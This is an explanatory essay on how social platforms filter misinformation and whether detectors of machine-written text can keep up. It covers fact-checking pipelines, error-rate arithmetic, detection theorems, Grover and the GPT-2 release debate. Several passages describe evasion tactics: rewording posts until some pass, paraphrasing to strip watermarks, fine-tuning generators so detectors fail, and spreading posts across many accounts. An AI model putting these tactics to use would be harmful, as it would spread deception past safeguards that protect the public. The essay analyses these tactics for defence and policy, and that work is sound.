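# Fake news, ranking algorithms and text generators: can filters keep pace with machine-generated misinformation?

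## How platforms filter posts, and what they are looking for

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the poster's intent. Social media platforms such as Facebook and TikTok use filters against it. A filter is any automatic system that flags, labels, demotes or removes posts. Other automatic systems determine how many people see each post. Language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text and can therefore write it, have made false articles easy to produce and vary. Platforms have also begun to use language models to assess posts. People disagree about whether filters can keep pace, partly because they expect different things from them.

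### The terms

In *The science of fake news* (2018), Lazer, Baum and colleagues define fake news as fabricated information that mimics news media "in form but not in organizational process or intent". Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. A false report that a bank has collapsed is disinformation when a speculator invents it to push the share price down, but only misinformation when a worried customer passes it on in good faith.

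The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines "misinformation" more narrowly, as falsehoods that people share without meaning harm, and avoids the term "fake news" as inadequate and increasingly politicised. The wider sense of misinformation is more practical for filters, since a program can tell little about a poster's motives from reading a post. The rules in TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation* apply regardless of intent.

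The apparent size of the problem also depends on how fake news is defined. Rogers (2020), in *The scale of Facebook's problem depends upon how 'fake news' is classified*, looked at the election stories with the most likes, shares and comments on Facebook in early 2020. The ratio of fake to mainstream news was about 1 to 3.5 when he counted fiercely partisan sites as fake news, and 1 to 9 when he counted only impostor and conspiracy sites.

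Machine-generated misinformation is false content whose text, image, sound or video comes wholly or partly from an AI model. Establishing that the content is false and that AI was used to make it requires separate evidence for each.

### One post's path through a platform

Suppose a user uploads a TikTok video claiming that tea made from sweet wormwood, a common herb, cures malaria. According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), automatic systems scan the images, audio, title and description before anyone else can watch the video. Some of these systems are classifiers, programs that score how well a post fits a class, such as "false" or "machine-made". The video goes live if the scan finds no possible violation. Otherwise, the system removes it immediately if confidence is high, or passes it to a human moderator.

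The easiest way to deal with the tea video is to find an existing fact-check of its claim. Recognising that a new post repeats a claim that has already been checked is known as claim matching. TikTok's moderators consult a database of past fact-checks, and the company uses AI models to extract claims from videos so that moderators can assess them more quickly. Reusing fact-checks can save a great deal of work. Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported that in April 2020 Facebook put warning labels on about 50 million pieces of content about COVID-19 based on around 7,500 fact-checkers' articles, or roughly 6,700 labels per article.

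Matching has to be strict, though. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company labels posts that are the same or almost the same as one that fact-checkers have rated. It generally doesn't label similar claims that are worded differently, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true. For example, doctors do treat malaria with drugs derived from a compound in sweet wormwood, and a post that says so shares most of its vocabulary with the false post about the tea.

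If the claim is new, the platform has to rely on indirect signals, which don't test the claim itself. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) lists reports from users, comments that express disbelief and, in the United States, machine learning based on articles that fact-checkers had already reviewed. Such a classifier learns what false posts have tended to look like, so its score is best treated as a guess about which posts a person should review. Meta's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) similarly describes software that spots posts that may contain false claims and sends them to fact-checkers.

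While the video waits for review, the platform can limit its audience through the ranking algorithm, the program that orders the posts in a user's feed, usually by predicted engagement. Meta may temporarily demote a suspect post, which means showing it lower in the feed without removing it. TikTok may keep the video out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations, until the fact-checkers report back.

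The fact-checkers work for independent organisations. They may call sources, consult public data or authenticate footage before giving a verdict on the claim. The platform decides how to act on that verdict. Meta labels posts rated "False" or "Altered" and demotes them steeply. It demotes posts rated "Partly false" less steeply, and generally only labels those rated "Missing context". It does not penalise posts rated "Satire" or "True". Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* limits removal to misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or could interfere with voting. TikTok either removes harmful misinformation or restricts its reach. If the fact-checkers cannot reach a verdict, TikTok may label the video "unverified" and keep it out of the For You feed.

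So the tea video might disappear from TikTok but stay up on Facebook with a label and a small audience. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* exempts opinion and politicians' speech from this process. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta replaced the process in the United States with Community Notes in 2025 and is testing the same change in 16 Latin American countries. Users write these notes to correct posts, and a note appears only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful.

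Sometimes no person takes part in the decision. On 18 May 2026, TikTok removed a video as misinformation the day it was posted. TikTok's entry in the European Union's public database of moderation decisions, *Statement of reason details* (2026), lists both the detection and the decision as automatic. TikTok has said that technology alone can handle repeats of content that fact-checkers have already debunked, and this video may have been one. Outsiders can't tell, because the entry quotes the general rule but not the video's claim.

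### Four questions with separate answers

Engineers can build a filter to check whether a post is false, whether a machine made it, whether the accounts behind it are secretly working together, or whether it could do harm. Each check requires a different kind of evidence.

Checking whether a post is false requires comparing its claims with evidence from outside the post. The file alone is sometimes enough to tell whether a machine made it. The generator may have left a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets others recognise its output later. The file may also carry provenance data, which is signed information about how it was made and edited. TikTok reads one such format, Content Credentials, to label AI-made content from other platforms. Secret cooperation between accounts is more visible in what the accounts do than in what they post. Platforms call it coordinated inauthentic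 behaviour when the accounts also hide who runs them. Judging whether a post is harmful requires predicting what people will do after seeing it.

A detector of machine text and a detector of falsehood can disagree about the same article. If a local newspaper has a language model turn a correct table of football results into an article, a perfect detector of machine text would flag it, but a perfect detector of falsehood would let it through because it is true. In 2016, a website run from Macedonia published an invented quotation in which Hillary Clinton praised people like Donald Trump as honest. The story drew over 481,000 engagements on Facebook. Even a perfect detector of machine text would have missed it, because a person wrote it, years before the public had text generators that could write a passable news story.

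Satire is even harder for filters to handle. The best-known fake story of that year, in which Pope Francis endorsed Trump, began as satire, as Rogers notes, and a partisan site later circulated it as news. The false claim stayed the same, but readers could be expected to take it as a joke only in the first setting. A filter that reads only the text cannot detect that difference.

Coordination is also independent of truth. One person can secretly use fifty accounts to promote an accurate article, and someone sincere can post a false one. Platforms also leave up many falsehoods they consider harmless enough. TikTok, for example, does not prohibit myths that are simply inaccurate.

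Filters can also wrongly flag a post as harmful when nobody has claimed it is false. In *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes how TikTok removed a video in which a Full Fact staff member gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok cited a rule on violent and criminal behaviour and said its automated systems had identified the violation. It rejected an appeal, then reinstated the video and attributed the removal to a moderation error.

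### How to count a filter's mistakes

Suppose that out of 100 posts, 10 are false and 90 are acceptable. The share that is misinformation, here 10%, is called the prevalence, and it can also be measured as a share of views. A filter flags 17 of the posts, as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable posts | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All posts | 17 | 83 | 100 |

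Recall is the share of false posts that the filter catches (8 out of 10, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it flags by mistake (9 out of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged posts that are false (8 out of 17, or 47%). More than half of the posts this filter flags are acceptable, even though it sorts 89 of the 100 posts correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a filter that never flagged anything would sort 90 correctly.

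Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If the 10 false posts are among 1,000 posts, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate still catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 99 of the 990 acceptable posts, so its precision falls to about 7%.

All these figures also depend on the threshold, which is the score at which the platform chooses to act. A lower threshold catches more false posts but also flags more acceptable ones. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a particular threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random false post above a random acceptable one. In the example there are 900 ways to pair a false post with an acceptable one. If the false post has the higher score in 810 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The same measures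 apply to detectors of machine-made text, but a detector that does well at one task may not do well at the other. A detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision when the posts it looks for are rare.

The numbers that platforms publish often measure something else. TikTok reports that over 96% of the content its automated technology removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. This figure measures how quickly the technology removed the posts it caught. To estimate recall, someone would have to check a random sample of all posts, including those that no system flagged.

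### From the 2016 election to public text generators

The US presidential election of 2016 made fake news a public issue. In an analysis for BuzzFeed News that November, Craig Silverman found that the 20 most successful false election stories on Facebook had drawn about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments in the last three months of the campaign, against 7.4 million for the top 20 stories from 19 major news sites. Facebook replied that top stories were a tiny fraction of the total, and exposure may have been modest. Lazer and colleagues cite an estimate that the average American encountered one to three fake stories in the month before the vote, though they think it is probably too low. In *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News*, Mosseri (2016) announced Facebook's first response, which relied on user reports, outside fact-checkers, a "disputed" flag and a possible lower place in the feed.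 By 2018 Facebook was also using machine learning. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and listed misleading news articles among its possible malicious uses. It released the model in stages, and MIT Technology Review reported a study by OpenAI's collaborators at Cornell University which found that readers took GPT-2's articles for genuine news nearly as often as articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI published the largest version later that year, partly to help others detect its output, and the same year academic researchers built Grover, a model that could both write fake news and detect it. In November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, which let anyone with a web browser generate a plausible article on any subject.

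### Four views

Pessimists expect filters to fall behind, because language models can produce new falsehoods and new wordings faster than anyone can check them. Others answer that the models best at writing fake news are also the best at recognising it. A third group argues that the number of false posts matters much less than how many people see them, so platforms should fix their ranking algorithms. A fourth wants platforms to spend less effort judging content and more checking where files came from and how the accounts that spread them behave.

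## The case that filters will fall behind

Even if today's filters are good, pessimists worry that a filter with fixed error rates lets through more false posts as more arrive, and that language models have made false posts easy to write and vary. They can also point to a theorem that limits how well any detector can recognise machine-written text.

### Volume

In an invented example, a platform receives 1 billion posts a day, of which 1%, or 10 million, are false. Its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The filter catches 9 million false posts and misses 1 million. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 million acceptable posts, or 19.8 million. Only 9 million of the 28.8 million flagged posts are false, so precision is 31%.

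The filter flags more acceptable posts than false ones because there are 99 acceptable posts for every false one. Now suppose language models double the number of false posts, or multiply it by ten, while the total stays at 1 billion and the filter's error rates don't change.

| False posts a day | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | All flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9 million | 1 million | 19.8 million | 28.8 million | 31% |
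| 20 million | 18 million | 2 million | 19.6 million | 37.6 million | 48% |
| 100 million | 90 million | 10 million | 18 million | 108 million | 83% |

As fake news increases, precision rises and each flag becomes more reliable, because a larger share of the posts the filter examines are false. But when the number of false posts doubles, so does the number the filter misses. Among the posts it doesn't flag, about 0.1% are false in the top row and 1.1% in the bottom row. Without a filter, the share in the top row would have been 1%, so a tenfold increase in false posts would cancel out the filter's benefit.

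To keep misses at 1 million a day, the platform would have to raise recall to 95% if false posts doubled and to 99% if they increased tenfold. It could do this by lowering the filter's threshold, but that would cause more false alarms. If 95% recall came with a 4% false positive rate, the filter would wrongly flag 39.2 million posts a day in the doubled case, and precision would drop back to 33%.

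More false posts also mean more work for moderators. If reviewing a flagged post takes 30 seconds, one moderator can review 960 in an eight-hour day, and the platform initially needs 30,000 moderators. Doubling the false posts raises this to about 39,000. The workload less than doubles because most of the posts flagged originally were false alarms, and these don't increase. But if the platform keeps only 30,000 moderators, 8.8 million flagged posts a day go unreviewed. If moderators review posts in random order, about 4.2 million of the unreviewed ones are false, more than twice as many as the filter missed. The platform can leave the unreviewed posts up or act on the filter's flags alone, which are wrong slightly more than half the time.

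This arithmetic is somewhat unfair to platforms because it ignores how many people see each post and treats every false post as a separate problem, although many are copies. With claim matching, a million copies of one hoax may need only one check. A million different falsehoods, or one falsehood worded a million ways, would be harder for a platform to handle.

But recall may not stay at 90%. Machine-written falsehoods can differ from the human-written ones used to train older filters. AIhub's *Understanding AI-generated misinformation and evaluating algorithmic and human solutions* describes an early test in which a detector missed 27 of 500 false items from the language model GPT-3, compared with 2 written by people.

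### Cost

Whether anyone would produce false posts in such numbers depends partly on their cost. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used press reports about Russian operations to estimate the cost of writing propaganda by hand. The jobs paid roughly $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and employers expected 5 to 25 posts or comments an hour, so each post cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44 across the range. At 2023 commercial prices, a language model could write a post of about 40 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) for $0.0006 to $0.0024. Musser allowed up to $0.024 per post for propagandists who ran a model on their own computers.

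A propagandist who posted everything the model wrote would always save money. That may be good enough when the aim is only to distract people, but Musser expected most operations to have a person review the drafts. Reviewing costs less than writing, but some of the drafts are useless. Let *c* be the cost of writing a post by hand, *g* the cost of generating a draft, *a* the number of times faster a person can review a draft than write one, and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. The model pays for itself when

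(*c*/*a* + *g*) / *p* < *c*

For example, suppose that paying a person to write a post costs 44 cents, that reviewing a draft takes a quarter as long as writing one, and that a model generates a draft for 1 cent. Each draft then costs 12 cents, including 11 for the reviewer. If three quarters of the drafts are usable, a usable post costs 16 cents. If only a quarter are usable, it costs 48 cents, and the propagandist would spend slightly less without the model.

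Nobody knew how much faster reviewing was, so Musser drew values between 2 and 10 at random, along with random wages and writing speeds, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times. On average, the model became worthwhile once about 25% of its drafts were usable. At 75%, it saved more than $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, about two thirds of the cost of writing them. Campaigns of that size existed before language models were much use to propagandists. Musser estimated from data Twitter had released that operations linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, though some campaigns in the data relied on simple automation.

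A saving of $3 million is modest for a government, and the greater variety of text may matter more for filtering. Human propagandists often save time by pasting the same text repeatedly, which helps platforms find coordinated accounts. A language model can give each account its own wording for a fraction of a cent. Musser mentions this as a quality improvement that the cost figures leave out.

Companies that run language models could monitor their customers and close the accounts of those who generate propaganda. Musser calculates that this adds little to propagandists' costs when they can switch to a model that anyone can download. If the downloadable model is 90% as reliable as the commercial one, and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

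Musser's analysis covers only the cost of writing. Running many false accounts and finding an audience can cost more. Cheap text doesn't remove those expenses, but AI may be starting to reduce them. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that US adversaries have used chatbots to plan large propaganda campaigns. The story relies on independent researchers and unnamed people familiar with US intelligence, and it was unclear whether these countries were using the same tactics against the midterm elections.

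In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), former Facebook data engineer and whistleblower Frances Haugen argues that propagandists can also defeat moderation by repeatedly tweaking a post, because "some of them are going to get through". She calls a high-quality information operation "super, super cheap" to run compared with 2016. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this kind of evasion, in which a language model keeps the false claim but changes the style, the sentiment or the cues that make a text seem credible.

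A rough calculation shows why this worries people. Suppose that a filter stops 99% of the versions of a false claim, and that each version has the same independent chance of getting through. A propagandist then needs 100 versions, on average, to get one through. At Musser's prices, 100 versions would cost $44 to write by hand and between 6 cents and $2.40 to generate. If the filter stopped 99.9% instead, these costs would rise tenfold, but the generated versions would still cost $24 or less.

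Assuming independence probably makes evading the filter look too easy. A filter that recognises the claim, whatever its wording, may stop all 100 versions. The platform can also close an account after each failed attempt, and replacing it takes time or money. But a propagandist who finds one version that gets through can post many more like it.

Platforms can use cheap language models too. In the example above, doubling the false posts would mean generating 10 million more a day, at a cost of between $6,000 and $240,000 at 2023 prices. The platform would then have 8.8 million more flagged posts to review each day. If moderators cost $10 an hour, reviewing these by hand would cost about $730,000 a day. If a language model could review each post for $0.0024, the higher of the two commercial prices for writing one, it would cost about $21,000 a day.

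That comparison is only illustrative, since it applies a 2023 price for writing a short post to the different task of judging one, and it doesn't show how good the judgement would be. But it does suggest that the cost argument is strongest where people still have to do the checking, and much weaker where a program can do it. Wei and colleagues therefore want researchers to consider budgets when they evaluate defences, instead of relying on accuracy in a fixed test.

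### A limit on detecting machine-written text

Volume and cost would matter less if platforms could recognise machine-written posts and give them extra scrutiny. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on how well any detector can recognise machine-written text from the text alone.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which measures how well the best possible rule for sorting texts into two piles separates the two sources. If that rule puts 60% of machine texts but only 40% of human texts in the first pile, TV is the difference, 0.2. TV is 0 if people and machines produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

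A detector with a given threshold sorts texts into two piles, so the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of machine and human texts. When TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts.

The limit on AUROC follows from this. Draw a square with sides of length 1. Plot the false positive rate along the bottom and recall up the side, and trace the curve that a detector follows as its threshold changes. AUROC is the area under that curve. A detector that guesses follows the diagonal. No detector's curve can rise more than TV above the diagonal, so every curve leaves at least a triangle uncovered in the top left corner. The two equal sides of the triangle have length 1 − TV, and its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from the whole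 square gives

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55.

The theorem applies to every detector, however good, and to any two sources of text, such as a particular group of people and a model trained to imitate them. But it doesn't establish how large TV is, or whether TV shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it does, and they offer two experiments in support. The assumption is plausible because language models learn by predicting text that people wrote.

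In one experiment, they trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, simple enough to calculate TV exactly. In the other, they compared text from four sizes of GPT-2 with text from the web. There are too many possible texts to estimate TV directly, so they divided the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with the name of its group. TV fell as the models got larger in both experiments.

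This is weak evidence about current models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and replacing tokens with groups can hide differences between texts but can't create new ones, so the measured distance could fall while the real distance stayed the same. Developers can also increase TV on purpose by adding a watermark, which makes a model's text statistically different from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the limit on AUROC can then be close to 1. This helps only if the generator uses a watermark and nobody removes it by paraphrasing.

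### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but think it makes detection look too hard. A platform often has more than one text to examine. To judge whether a program runs a Twitter account, for instance, it can look at everything the account has posted, and small differences between human and machine text add up across the posts.

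For example, suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.2. Someone who sees one toss can guess which coin it came from with at most 60% accuracy. After 100 tosses of the same coin, guessing from whether heads or tails came up more often is right about 98% of the time.

For texts, nobody knows exactly how the two kinds differ, so mathematicians look for a guaranteed minimum distance. The proof by Chakraborty and colleagues implies that the distance between two collections of *n* independent texts is at least 1 − 2e^(−*n*·TV²/2). For 100 texts and a TV of 0.2, this is 0.73. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, prove a sharper inequality in pure mathematics, which implies a minimum of 1 − e^(−*n*·TV²/2), or 0.86 in this case.

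If half the accounts are machine-run, the best detector classifies an account correctly with probability (1 + distance)/2, which is at least 0.93 here. Its AUROC must also be at least 0.93, compared with at most 0.68 for a single text. In a small experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier's AUROC also rose, from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same source.

Longer texts can also help because they give a detector more evidence, and short posts from new accounts remain the hardest to judge. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* criticises the original limit for leaving out both the number of texts and their length.

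The number of texts a detector needs rises quickly as machine text gets closer to human text. Halving TV quadruples the number needed for the same guarantee. With a TV of 0.1, a detector needs 400 texts to guarantee an AUROC of 0.93, and with a TV of 0.02 it needs 10,000. An account that posts ten times a day would take almost three years to write that many, and the campaign it served might be long over by then.

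The 100 texts also have to be independent, and an account's posts often aren't. A hundred posts about the same election give a detector less evidence than a hundred on unrelated subjects. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to related texts and find that detection is still possible but requires more texts. An account that mixes human-written and generated posts doesn't fit the basic setup either, because the proof assumes all the texts come from one source.

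Propagandists can also spread their posts over more accounts. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) mentions a network of 200,000 accounts that X took down. If a propagandist divided Musser's hypothetical 10 million posts among that many accounts, each would have only 50. With a TV of 0.2, the guaranteed AUROC for a single account would fall to 0.82. The platform could do better by pooling posts from several accounts, but it would first need some other reason to think the same people ran them.

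The limit from Sadasivan and colleagues applies to every possible detector, whereas the guarantee for many texts applies only to the best one, which compares how likely the texts are under each source. To build it, engineers would need to know how often people and the unknown model produce any given text. They can only estimate this, so a real detector may fall well short of the guarantee. The reply from Chakraborty and colleagues refutes the claim that good language models make detection impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that platforms can detect machine-generated text in practice.

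### What the theorem means for false posts

Both results are about whether a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is true. Even if TV fell to 0, so that nobody could do better than guess which posts came from a machine, the claim that sweet wormwood tea cures malaria would be no harder to refute. A doctor or a fact-checker could still compare it with the medical evidence.

The mathematics holds for any two collections of texts, so one collection can be false posts and the other true posts. The limit then applies to any classifier that tries to separate them by wording alone. "The bridge reopened on Monday" and "The bridge reopened on Tuesday" are written in the same style, and at most one of them is true. If language models let people who spread falsehoods write just like careful reporters, the distance between the two collections will shrink, and classifiers trained on older false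 posts will become less accurate.

Checking a post against outside evidence gives the filter more to observe than the post itself, such as the city's notice about the bridge. A true post and a false one may be almost identical in wording, but only the true one matches the notice. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for filters that judge posts by style, but against filters that check claims, the pessimists have to rely on their other arguments: whether evidence exists, how long it takes to find, and how much each check costs.

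## The case that the best generator makes the best detector

Optimists think machine-written text still carries traces of its origin, even as it gets closer to human text, and that programs that can write such text are the best suited to finding them. The 2019 study that introduced Grover brought the idea wide attention.

### Writing and detecting with one model

A language model takes the beginning of a text and gives every possible next token a probability. A program writes by picking a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. It can examine an existing text by running the same calculation at each point and looking up the probability of the token that comes next.

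Suppose a news story begins "The mayor opened the new". A model might give "bridge" a probability of 20% and "abattoir" 0.01%. If the model writes the story, it will choose "abattoir" about once in 10,000 times, but a reporter will write "abattoir" whenever that is what the mayor opened. An article with many improbable words is therefore more likely to come from a person.

To score a text of *N* tokens, programs usually average the negative logarithms of the probabilities:

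score = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token, given all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, "bridge" adds 1.6 to the sum and "abattoir" adds 9.2. Machine-written text tends to have a low score, but so do weather forecasts written by people. *DetectGPT* (2023) deals with this by comparing a passage with slightly reworded versions of itself. A model's own text tends to become less probable when it is reworded, because the model usually generates probable words to begin with. Rewording human text raises its probability more often. The method needs no training examples of machine text, yet on text from GPT-3 and another model of the same size, its average AUROC matched that of detectors trained for the task.

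### The Grover study

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained a model called Grover on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 outlets. They split each article into outlet, date, authors, headline and body, and left out fields at random during training so that Grover learned to generate any field from the others. A user could enter the web address of the *New York Times*, a date and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", and Grover would write the article in the newspaper's style. It could then invent an author and replace the headline with one that suited the article better.

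The researchers asked online workers to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: ordinary news by people, ordinary news by Grover, propaganda by people, and Grover's versions of that propaganda, written from the same headlines and other details. Grover's ordinary news scored below the human version, but its propaganda scored higher than the originals for trustworthiness, 2.42 out of 3 against 2.19. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the result is mainly about style and doesn't show that anyone believed the claims.

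To turn Grover into a detector, the researchers added a small layer that uses the model's internal state at the end of an article to classify the article as human-written or machine-written. They trained this detector on 5,000 of Grover's articles and 5,000 from real outlets, then tested it on 8,000 others, half of them machine-written. They did the same with GPT-2 and with BERT, a Google model designed for analysing text. The table shows how often each detector was right. Model sizes are given in parameters, the values that training adjusts.

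| Detector | Articles by Grover, 1.5 billion | Articles by Grover, 355 million | Articles by Grover, 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover, 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT, 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover, 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

Zellers and colleagues summarise the result as 92% accuracy for Grover against 73% for the best existing detector. The best rival in the table reaches 70% against the largest Grover, because the table uses the writing settings that were hardest for each detector. Much of the gap comes from size, since no rival was as large as the biggest Grover. Among the medium-sized detectors, Grover leads GPT-2 by 9 points and BERT by 11.5. Grover's detectors were right about 90% of the time against a generator of their own size, at least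 98% against a smaller one and at most 80% against a larger one. On these results, a platform would want a model at least as large as the propagandist's.

A detector with 92% accuracy would also be less useful on a platform than it sounds. If only 1% of articles were machine-written and the detector misclassified 8% of both human-written and machine-written articles, only about one in ten of the articles it flagged would be machine-written.

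The detector also needed many examples. When it was trained on 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover and no other machine text, its accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. When the researchers added articles from the medium-sized Grover to bring the total to 5,000, accuracy rose to about 78%. It approached 92% as more of the examples came from the largest model, and reached 98% with further examples.

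Zellers and colleagues offer an explanation for Grover's lead. Grover learned to predict each word from text that people had written, but when it writes an article it has to continue its own text, so small oddities build up and the article drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. Developers limit the drift by restricting the generator to the most probable words, for example those that together account for 96% of the probability at each step, but this leaves a different trace. If a person's word choices fall inside this set 96% of the time, the chance that all 100 words of a paragraph do so is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%, whereas every word in the machine's paragraph does. A detector can exploit this only if its own probabilities show which words the generator left out, and a model closely related to the generator can best estimate those probabilities.

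Later work makes the similarity between generator and detector look less important. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, found that RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that isn't designed to write text, detected GPT-2's text better than GPT-2 did. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023), Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues found that small and partly trained models worked best across many generators, and that it mattered little whether the detector and generator had been trained on the same data. These results don't strictly conflict with Grover's, because Mireshghallah and colleagues wanted one detector for all generators, while Grover's detector had thousands of examples from a single one. But they do suggest that the best generator may not generally make the best detector, even though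 it did in one 2019 comparison.

### Detecting falsehood from word probabilities

The labels in the Grover study recorded whether a person or a machine wrote each article, not whether it was true. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference (2019), which published the study, objected that the work risked confusing "fake text" with "fake news". In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared honest and deceptive uses of language models that complete or edit a writer's text. They found that style could reveal that a machine had written something, but not whether it was false. People tend to write differently when they lie, whereas a language model's style stays much the same whether the text is true or false.

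Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, think word probabilities can reveal more than style does. Their method, LIFE, instructs a language model to rewrite news as fake, then runs an existing article through the model and records the probability of each token in the article. These probabilities should be higher if another model produced the article under a similar instruction than if the article came from an honest instruction.

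On average they were, and the difference was statistically significant in 55% of the 4,084 pairs of real and fake celebrity stories the researchers compared, all of them machine-written. Padding that could appear in any story hid some of the signal, so the researchers added a step that selects the most informative sentences. A classifier estimates the odds that the article is fake, then repeats the estimate with one sentence blanked out at a time. LIFE uses the sentences that change the odds most. This raised the share of significant pairs to 72%, or to 63% in a smaller collection that mixed human and machine writing. A neural network then uses the sequence of probabilities from these sentences to judge whether the article is fake. It outperformed earlier methods in the researchers' tests.

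Both texts in each celebrity pair were machine-written, so LIFE can't have succeeded there just by detecting machine-written text. That is a real advance on Grover. But LIFE detects evidence of a dishonest instruction rather than of a false claim. If a press officer asks a chatbot to tidy up a statement that happens to be false, the instruction is innocent but the result is still misinformation.

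### The dispute over releasing GPT-2

Zellers and colleagues concluded that researchers should release strong generators, because defenders would otherwise have little protection against them. Three months earlier, OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 and released a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text at scale. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give others time to discuss the risks.

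Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy makes sense for destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them. Stalin could deceive people by erasing enemies from photographs because few knew it was possible. Photoshop let anyone alter photographs, and people learned to distrust them.

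Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that people can't treat text as they treat photographs, because they communicate mostly in words. He worried more about floods of short comments that create a false appearance of public support than about long articles. Fake comments opposing net neutrality rules in the United States had been detectable because their format was nearly identical, but a language model could vary each one. Zelikman expected others to reproduce GPT-2 within months, but thought delaying the full model's release would give lawmakers a chance to respond.

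In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers put the cost of training the largest Grover at $35,000, which a serious propagandist could easily afford. He also thought the model wrote too poorly, and needed too much human direction, to do significant damage. His team published the smaller versions but restricted access to the largest, giving it to more than 30 research groups after checking their applications. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute that helped build Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

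As predicted, others soon reproduced GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues built their own version at Brown University while OpenAI was still withholding the largest one, as they described in *OpenGPT-2*. Delaying release also fails if the model leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the trained parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer began offering access to a hosted version.

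The detection argument was less conclusive than the replication argument. Defenders need examples of a model's output to train a detector, but they can get those without the model. In May 2019 OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each size and setting of GPT-2, including samples from the full model, which it was still withholding. Such samples are less helpful if propagandists train a model further on their own material. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute did this with material from four extremist ideologies, and detectors had low accuracy on the resulting text.

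When OpenAI released the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also released a detector, based on RoBERTa, that caught about 95% of the model's text. The company considered this too inaccurate to use without other evidence, such as data about the accounts involved, and acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

### Adversarial training

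Engineers can try to prepare a detector for evasion through adversarial training. A generator produces fake articles, and the detector learns to tell them from real ones. The engineers then adjust the generator according to which fakes got through, and repeat the process. The detector should learn more from fakes tailored to its weaknesses than from a fixed collection.

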